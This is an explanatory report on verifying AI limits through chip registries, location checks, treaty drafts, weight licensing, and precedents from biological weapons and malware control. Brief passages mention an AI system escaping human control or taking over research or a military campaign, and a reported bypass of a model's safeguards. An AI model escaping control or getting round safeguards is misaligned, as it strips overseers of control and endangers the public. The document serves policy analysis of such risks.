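Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details. Each chip has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time. If a smuggler takes 100 chips from a warehouse, its stock falls by 100, so a material balance works for chips much as it does for thiodiglycol.

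Chips differ from chemical precursors in two ways that matter for enforcement. A chemical plant uses up its precursors, so a state that wants more weapons has to keep buying them, but a smuggled chip can work for years. Chips also have far more legitimate buyers than thiodiglycol does, and governments compete to attract those buyers.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would follow each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The manufacturer would enter its serial number, and every later owner would report sales, moves and failures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification, many data centres don't train AI, and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Inspectors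 could start counting chips in person almost immediately, with existing technology.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for records of computing work. Suppose the registry lists one million chips and inspectors check a random sample of them. The table shows how many chips they need to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 300 |
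| 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 13 | About 206,000 |

Inspectors could easily discover the loss of a whole data centre's worth of chips. In this example, they would have to check a fifth of the world's stock to notice 13 missing chips, and then distinguish theft from ordinary breakdowns and clerical errors.

Remote checks could cover far more chips than visits. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes a design that relies on trusted "landmark" servers. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 5 milliseconds sets a limit on the distance:

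5 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2 = 500 km.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in under 26 milliseconds, the chip could be in Malaysia, as its owner has declared, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a round trip there would take at least that long. A slow reply proves less, because network congestion also delays replies from chips that are where their owners say they are. The method can show that a chip has left the region but not that it has moved across town. MIRI also warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret keys from today's chips and fake their location.

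Chip smuggling is already a large business. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through Southeast Asia in three months of 2025. Grunewald says a typical smuggler imports chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabels them and ships them on. Some consignments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

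Nvidia has begun to require location checks from some customers. On 30 November 2026, it told "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States that they would have to install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects operating data and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also attest that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

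The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, equal to only 5 to 7% of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024 alone. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it would inspect.

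A law may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to demand location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval the act needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one.

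### Who is renting the chips

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing anything, so a regulator also needs to know who is using each chip. The closest equivalent to an end-use certificate is a customer check by the cloud provider. The provider would identify the customer and its owners, ask what the computing is for, and report large training runs to the regulator.

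The Commerce Department proposed rules of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024, but they never took effect. It returned to the problem in November 2026, as part of a wider argument over chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, the department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping to get restricted chips to China, and to six other companies in Southeast Asia.

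The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an operator can also need a licence when it starts using chips it already owns to serve such a customer. This goes further than the Convention's end-use certificates, because the duty continues after delivery. A front company can still deceive a provider, and a customer who wants only a dozen chips probably wouldn't be using "significant" computing power.

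### Chips that run only approved work

A more ambitious approach is to build the rules into the chip. MIRI suggests chips that can run finished models but cannot train new ones. These would have to be designed specifically to prevent training. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might still use them for training, even though they would be inefficient. Another proposal attaches a small second computer to each AI chip to monitor what it does. The monitor would have to resist tampering, but its job is simple enough that it might be easier to make than the AI chip.

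Chips of this kind could make inspections less frequent and less intrusive, if states trusted them. China has little reason to trust an American design. Free Times traces China's scepticism partly to 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, and Nvidia was rebuked over the idea. An international agreement would probably need hardware that both sides had helped to design and could take apart.

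| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | On general release since May; Nvidia has announced a requirement for foreign neoclouds but no start date |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote use of chips | Passed by the House of Representatives |
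| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling | Passed by the Senate in May |
| Chips built to run only approved work | Proposals and research |

All the laws in the table are American and aim to preserve a national lead. The whistleblower bill would pay informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It could produce insider reports that an international inspectorate would also want, but an inspectorate could not rely on national rules that change with policy. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Meanwhile, Congress was preparing to ban sales of more advanced chips.

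### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's researchers have written the most detailed draft treaty that relies on control of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks until researchers know how to do it safely. Its drafters fear that such an AI would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they think learning to build it safely may take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, which the drafters expect nearly every country to join eventually.

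The draft divides training runs into three classes:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

These limits are low by current standards. Under them, developers could not have trained two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). The drafters set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could do far more harm than one that is too low.

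To enforce the limits, governments would gather the world's existing AI chips into monitored sites. They would find the chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The drafters reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

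Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The version published by If Anyone Builds It defines a cluster so that an owner can't avoid the limit by rearranging the same machines. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between them faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job. Three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, but two would not.

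At the sustained speed used in the earlier examples, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the prohibited level:

16 × 400 trillion = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or 5.0 years.

They would reach 10²² operations in 18 days. A small group could therefore carry out a run that required approval without seeking it, but would have great difficulty carrying out a prohibited one.

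Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips at the monitored sites. They would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Better security features on the chips could later reduce the need for inspectors. For training runs in the middle class, inspectors would also confirm that the developer used only approved methods.

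Non-members would face export controls on chips and on the equipment for making them. If Anyone Builds It proposes a version in which only members could own clusters that could matter for superintelligence, a rule about as strict as the Convention's for Schedule 2 chemicals. That version also copies the OPCW's three governing bodies but lets them act faster. The Director-General could change a training limit immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. A majority of the council would also have to approve each challenge inspection, which would make inspections easier to block than under the Convention.

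### Weaknesses its drafters accept

The drafters believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in November 2025. They are less confident about later dates, mainly because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, the slower of the two rates used earlier, then after three years sixteen unmonitored chips could take just 67 days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. The drafters warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if possible.

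The draft treaty would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Its drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. The drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and this may be the hardest part of the treaty to accept. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect research that a mathematician does in their head at home. Researchers also sometimes make large advances without warning. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computing 7.2-fold by itself.

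Leaving chips in use is also risky because a government that abandoned the treaty could seize the monitored sites in its territory and start a large training run at once. The drafters think that if states instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others time to react. They decided against destroying them because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

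The agreement's most serious limitation for copied models is that it relies on preventing dangerous models from being created. Its drafters say that states need to act before anyone has trained one. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, they accept that governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures than the draft contains.

### Thirteen chips

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes very few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. For a model with one trillion parameters, the weights alone require:

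At 8 bits per parameter: 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips.

At 4 bits per parameter: 500 gigabytes ÷ 80 = 6.25, so 7 chips.

Both are under MIRI's cluster limit of 16 chips, so a person with a stolen copy could buy enough hardware for roughly $220,000 to $400,000 at 2025 prices and run the model without breaking the rule. Renting would be cheaper, at about $940 a day for thirteen chips, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour.

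Serving many users is different. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the earlier example of a service that produces 100 billion tokens a day would need:

2 × 1 trillion × 100 billion = 2 × 10²³ operations a day.

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so the service needs at least 5,800 chips. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely sustain that speed while generating text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of chips needed.

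| Task, for a model with a trillion parameters | Chips |
|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens in 130 days | 20,000 |
| Producing 100 billion tokens a day | At least 5,800 |
| Holding one copy at 8 bits | 13 |
| Holding one copy at 4 bits | 7 |

Chip controls therefore constrain training and mass use far more than a single running copy. An AI system that takes over much of a country's research or runs a military campaign would probably need thousands of chips, which the registry could expose. But a criminal group that wants help finding flaws in software may need only one copy. On the same optimistic assumptions, thirteen chips can produce about 225 million tokens a day, far more than such a group could read, although it could use other software to act on the output.

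Supporters of chip control can reply that the owner of a single copy can't cheaply turn it into a much stronger model, and that defenders with lawful access to thousands of chips can run the same or better models to find and repair weaknesses first. This reply is reasonable where defence is possible and quick, but weaker for threats such as biological weapons, which defenders may need years to prepare for. MIRI's drafters make a similar point when they reject defence as a substitute for a halt.

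### What people can already run at home

Most proposals for chip control do not cover gaming cards and ordinary computers. MIRI considers most of these devices too weak to need monitoring for now but expects states to revise that judgment as methods improve. The devices' memory roughly limits the size of the models they can hold. At 4 bits per parameter, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters, and somewhat fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory.

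OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B takes up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, although training it took five times as much computing as MIRI's treaty would allow. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, barely enough for a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. The computer reads its memory at about 800 gigabytes per second, so a model of that size that used all its parameters for every token would produce fewer than two tokens a second. Models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token run much faster.

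Models that people can download are not far behind the best. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in the National Law Review, reports two estimates from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place it within one generation of the American leaders.

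These estimates depend on the test, since a model can be close to the leaders in programming but further behind in biology. They still suggest that keeping a closed model secret delays the spread of similar capabilities by months rather than years, as long as open-weight developers can keep training. A cap on training would lengthen that delay, because those developers also need large clusters.

The narrow gap is also cited as evidence in the dispute over chip controls. A Lawfare article argues that three years of US restrictions failed to hold China back, and that trying to preserve the American lead may even have sped up its loss. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the restrictions limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that more efficient methods helped DeepSeek produce highly competitive models anyway.

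The record shows that chip shortages don't stop a capable competitor from following closely, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty like MIRI's. The American restrictions left China with many chips and were weakened by smuggling and overseas rentals, and the Chinese government wanted its companies to succeed regardless. Under a treaty that China had joined, its own police would be looking for unregistered chips. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without any restrictions.

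### Licensing the weights

Governments have also tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. *The open weight paradox* dates the start of the withdrawal to 13 May 2025, when the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it.

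Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration imposed a much more sudden control. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fable is a version of Mythos with additional safeguards for public use. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic called the methods simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

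The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Export law allows this, but the Biden administration had generally avoided such restrictions on emerging technology because of their effect on American businesses, according to former White House official Chris McGuire on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal novelties: the department treated the model itself as a controlled item, and it treated giving someone access to the model as an export.

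Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let certain trusted organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to same-day reports by Gold of CNN and by Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Public access to Fable returned on 1 July.

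The government could cut off access so quickly because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. Just Security distinguishes using a model on its developer's servers from possessing the weights, which also lets someone study the model to build a competitor.

The shutdown also had a drawback that treaty negotiators would have to consider. President Macron warned at the G7 summit that American companies would suffer if their government could impose a shutdown overnight, according to National Law Review. Foreign customers who fear another shutdown have a reason to choose downloadable models, which no government can switch off.

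China may restrict weights as well. In July 2026, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that might limit the transfer of model weights abroad. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the US and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights would raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

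Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". The two American measures support this. The 2025 rule exempted models that anyone could already copy, and the 2026 order worked on models that had never left their developer's servers. Before a model is published, a licensing rule applies to one developer, which the government can identify and inspect. Afterwards, the rule would have to apply to everyone who has downloaded the file. The chips and cloud services these people use are much easier to find than their copies of the model.

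## What happened with pathogens and malware

Governments have already tried to control pathogens and malware, two kinds of weapon that are easy to multiply. A small sample of a pathogen can be grown into a stockpile, and malware can be copied like any other file. States banned biological weapons half a century ago but never agreed on how to inspect for them, and they have not agreed on a treaty banning cyber weapons.

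### Counting germs

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, more than two decades before its chemical counterpart. Its central rule, an early form of the general purpose criterion, bars members from making or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) notes that the treaty has no inspection body and relies almost entirely on voluntary reports.

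The word "quantities" means much less for a living thing than for a chemical. Take an ordinary gut bacterium that divides every half hour when it has enough food. In 20 hours a single cell can double 40 times:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion cells, or about a gram.

An inspector could count the vials in a laboratory's freezer and find exactly the declared number even if someone had taken a droplet from one of them. A material balance therefore fails for pathogens for much the same reason as it fails for model weights.

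Equipment isn't much better evidence, because the vessels that grow bacteria for weapons also grow them for vaccines. According to *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), people even considered covering breweries in early efforts to restrict biological weapons. A laboratory can also be cleaned up far more quickly than a nerve agent plant. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, since an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme.

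Lewis uses the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 to show how hard it is to judge a site from a distance. Satellite images and soil samples had seemed to implicate the plant. He describes the suspicion as biological, but the United States said at the time that it had found an ingredient of the chemical nerve agent VX. The example applies to remote evidence in general.

Inspectors can sometimes do better by counting supplies, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture that laboratories feed to bacteria. Its hospitals could have used only a small part of that, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. The inspectors' success supports tracking AI chips when nobody can count copies of a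 model, although they had far greater powers than any voluntary treaty would give them, and the programme had bought in bulk.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

By the 1990s, members of the biological treaty knew that it had not stopped the Soviet Union from running a huge secret weapons programme. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement that would give the treaty legally binding checks. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a complete draft of about 200 pages in spring 2001.

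The draft borrowed a good deal from the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would have declared their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some other sites, such as vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, mainly to check that the declarations were accurate. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

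On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the draft and that rewording it would not help. The United States argued that a cheat could hide a weapons programme at an undeclared site or behind legitimate work at a declared one, so the visits would give little assurance. It also feared that inspectors would learn pharmaceutical companies' secrets and how the country planned to defend itself against biological attack, and that the protocol would weaken export controls.

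European governments and other supporters agreed that the visits could not prove a country innocent, but they thought declarations would still give members something to compare with intelligence and later reports. A state that wanted to cheat would have to keep its weapons work away from declared laboratories or disguise it from visitors, and either would make the work harder. Some advocates of verification were unhappy because negotiators had weakened the inspections to satisfy industry.

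The dispute was largely about the purpose of inspections. The American objection about undeclared sites was sound, but it also applied to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had joined four years earlier. Chemical inspectors could at least confirm how many tonnes had been removed from a declared stockpile. Biological inspectors would have had no comparable figure to check, so the benefits of inspection looked small compared with the risk of exposing secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that some critics thought came close to breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, which showed how hard it can be to distinguish defence from offence even when the facts are known.

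That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members' review conference broke up without a result. Members still exchange voluntary annual reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites official figures for 2025, when 113 members submitted reports and 74 of them restricted access. That means 39 of the 189 members, about one in five, made their reports public.

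Lewis thinks states have mostly avoided biological weapons because the weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. His short list of exceptions leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001, which Prior says infected 22 people and killed five in the United States. But if Lewis is broadly right, the treaty has depended on restraint that states would not show with AI, because a leading AI model is useful every day and its holder has little reason to fear keeping it.

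### The American proposal of 2025

After more than two decades of American opposition, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the biological treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The subject took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Fluegel reports that Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant".

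American officials explained the idea to other members at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states prepare their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he discussed verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI there. The United States had submitted no working paper to that month's negotiations.

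The more concrete proposals have come from outside government. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a one-year voluntary trial in which software would compare members' reports with public information such as budgets, patents and scientific papers. The software might detect that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing, or that purchases of certain equipment had jumped. A human analyst would then decide whether to suggest that members ask the state for an explanation. A system that relied on public information would mostly examine the states that are already most open. It also could not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory, which only the members can grant.

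Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, judge that proposals to use AI for detecting weapons programmes or supporting verification "remain largely untested". The wider talks have moved slowly. A working group set up in 2022 missed its December 2025 target for a final report, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' meeting that followed. One idea in the draft report was to create another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including binding ones.

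By September 2026 the negotiators had five days of talks left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had made progress on a system for reviewing new science but still disagreed about controls on transfers of biological materials. CBW Events (2026) reported that the only working paper submitted to the August session so far was from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. The last session was due in December 2026, and the results will go to a review conference in 2027.

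### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox is the pathogen that states can control most like a short list of files. Vaccination eliminated the disease, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Only two places are now allowed to hold the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO teams regularly inspect both for safety.

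The American declaration of smallpox stocks was wrong for decades without anyone intending to deceive, even though a single virus with two declared holders and no natural source should be unusually easy to inventory. In July 2014, staff clearing out a cold room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health near Washington found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Two contained virus that could still grow. WHO representatives watched the vials being destroyed in 2015 but could not rule out similar vials elsewhere.

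For years governments argued about whether to destroy the two official stocks as well. Supporters said destruction would remove the danger of theft or a laboratory accident. Opponents wanted to keep the live virus for testing drugs and vaccines, in case someone had kept a secret stock. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's members vote, recommended destruction by June 1999 and then repeatedly postponed it.

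In late 2016 WHO's advisers learned that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to be dangerous to people, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The sequence of the smallpox virus had been public since the 1990s. Supporters of destroying the old smallpox samples argued that they were no longer indispensable, since scientists could in principle recreate the virus. Opponents replied that a hostile group might one day recreate it too, which made research on treatments more urgent.

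Destroying the stocks would still remove two possible sources of an outbreak. But Walker's test for chemical weapons is how much advantage the remains give over starting from nothing, and DNA synthesis has reduced that advantage. Cheaper training likewise reduces the value of deleting an AI model.

WHO also bars laboratories other than the official two from holding more than 20% of the virus's genome. This resembles a rule for derived models, with the large difference that biologists can measure how much of a known sequence a sample contains.

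Control has partly moved to the companies that make DNA. Many screen customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, although these lists are poorly suited to detecting new or engineered ones, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The equivalent check for AI is asking who is renting a large number of chips.

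### A convention for cyber weapons

Malware is the closer precedent for AI because it too consists of files. Russia showed early interest in a cyber treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Just Security describes how the Russian official Vladislav Sherstyuk appealed to that model. Russia and the United States never agreed on one. In 2015 Russia and China signed a pact that included a promise not to hack each other.

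Kenneth Geers, an American analyst then at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, examined the comparison in *Cyber Weapons Convention* (2010). He called the chemical treaty a "useful model" and pointed out that 98% of the world's governments had ratified it. He drew five principles from it and considered how well each would work for computer networks:

| Principle | How Geers judged it for cyber weapons |
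|---|---|
| Political will | Transferable, if leaders see the threat as serious enough |
| Universality | Transferable, since attackers can route an attack through almost any country |
| Assistance | Transferable, as help for members in defending and repairing their networks |
| Prohibition | Difficult, because malicious code is hard to define |
| Inspection | Difficult, because there is far too much data and equipment to search |

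The principles Geers thought would transfer help states cooperate. They would be useful, but the chemical treaty is a disarmament agreement because of its prohibition and inspections.

The Italian research institute IAI notes that governments have not agreed on key terms, including what counts as a cyberattack. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* defines a cyberattack by what the attacker does to a computer system or its data. That definition works after an attack but gives an inspector little help with a stored program, because a criminal might use the same program to break into a bank that the bank's own security staff might use to test its defences.

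Governments also declare little that an inspector could check. Brown and Friedman observe in *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* that few countries disclose how much they spend on offensive or defensive cyber capabilities.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments did agree on a narrower measure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments, coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 the group extended these controls to certain tools for breaking into computers, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

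The new rules defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and to extract or change data or make the device run outside instructions. They required an export licence for the systems that companies sell to create, deliver and control intrusion software, and for the technical knowledge to develop it, but not for the intrusion software itself. The drafters were targeting spyware vendors and did not want people with infected laptops to break export law.

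Security researchers objected that the rule on technical knowledge would also apply to their work. Researchers often write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to show that the flaw is real. A German researcher who sent one to an American software company could have needed an export licence, and so could a multinational company whose engineers discussed an attack with colleagues abroad. Waiting for a licence would leave users exposed for longer.

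The objections became much louder in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a particularly broad version. The proposal received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship from a hacking contest in Japan that year because the rules there were difficult to comply with.

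The Commerce Department dropped its draft, and the United States asked the other governments to change the agreed text. In December 2017 the governments exempted technical information shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed the description of the controlled systems to emphasise command and control of an intrusion. American rules based on the new text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

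The revised controls can still require a spyware company to seek a licence, because it has an address, customers and a business it could lose. They do little about software that anyone can download, which the arrangement generally exempts. The drafters of an AI agreement would similarly have to decide whether to exempt open-weight models. They would also need to include exemptions for safety researchers from the start, because these researchers often have to treat a model as an attacker would.

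### From an intelligence agency to WannaCry

In 2017 the United States lost exclusive control of EternalBlue, a National Security Agency (NSA) cyber weapon that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to let an intruder run commands on another computer without its user clicking on anything. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other tools. How the group did so has never become public.

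| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a repair for the flaw, reportedly after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread |
| 27 June | NotPetya, another destructive program that uses EternalBlue, begins to spread |

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines by itself. It appeared 28 days after the publication and infected more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts. The outbreak slowed when the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. American officials estimated that NotPetya had caused about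 $10 billion in damage.

The NSA still had its own copy throughout, so an inventory would have shown nothing missing. Destroying that copy after the leak would have been pointless. Secrecy may have failed even before the public leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group that other researchers link to China had used variants of some of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an American attack. Using an AI model can expose it in a similar way, because a competitor can distil a model from its answers.

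Microsoft had published the patch 59 days before WannaCry, and computers that had installed it were protected against EternalBlue. This is encouraging, though AI has no full equivalent. Defenders can patch a flaw found with a stolen model, but whoever holds the model can use it to look for others.

### Where AI models fit

AI models pose the same main problem for inspectors as pathogens and malware, because a single surviving copy or sample can be enough to start again. But they differ from both in ways that partly help inspectors. The table uses the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model.

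| | Smallpox virus | WannaCry | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size as data | About 47 kilobytes for the genome | Under 4 megabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Needed to multiply it | Living cells and a laboratory, or infected people | A vulnerable Windows computer | Storage, and AI chips to run each copy |
| Source of the original | Nature | A small team, using a state's exploit | One of a few companies |
| What reduces the threat | Vaccination and treatment | Software repairs | Better defences and newer models |

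The size matters most during a theft. Over a home connection that uploads 10 million bits per second, WannaCry takes about three seconds to send. The model takes more than nine days:

8 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days.

That delay gives a monitored data centre a chance that the NSA may never have had with EternalBlue. It disappears on a fast connection.

Hardware is a more lasting limit on spread. WannaCry could run on an old office computer, while one full copy of the model needs a server with several advanced chips. A model that large could not spread through ordinary offices as WannaCry did, though it might spread through poorly guarded data centres.

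Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, so governments know where to look before a release. This is the best reason to expect more from AI controls than from controls on malware, which a talented individual can write at home. Most pathogens occur in nature. Smallpox was also confined to a few places after its eradication, but that took a worldwide vaccination campaign. AI development is concentrated from the start, though it may become less so as training gets cheaper.

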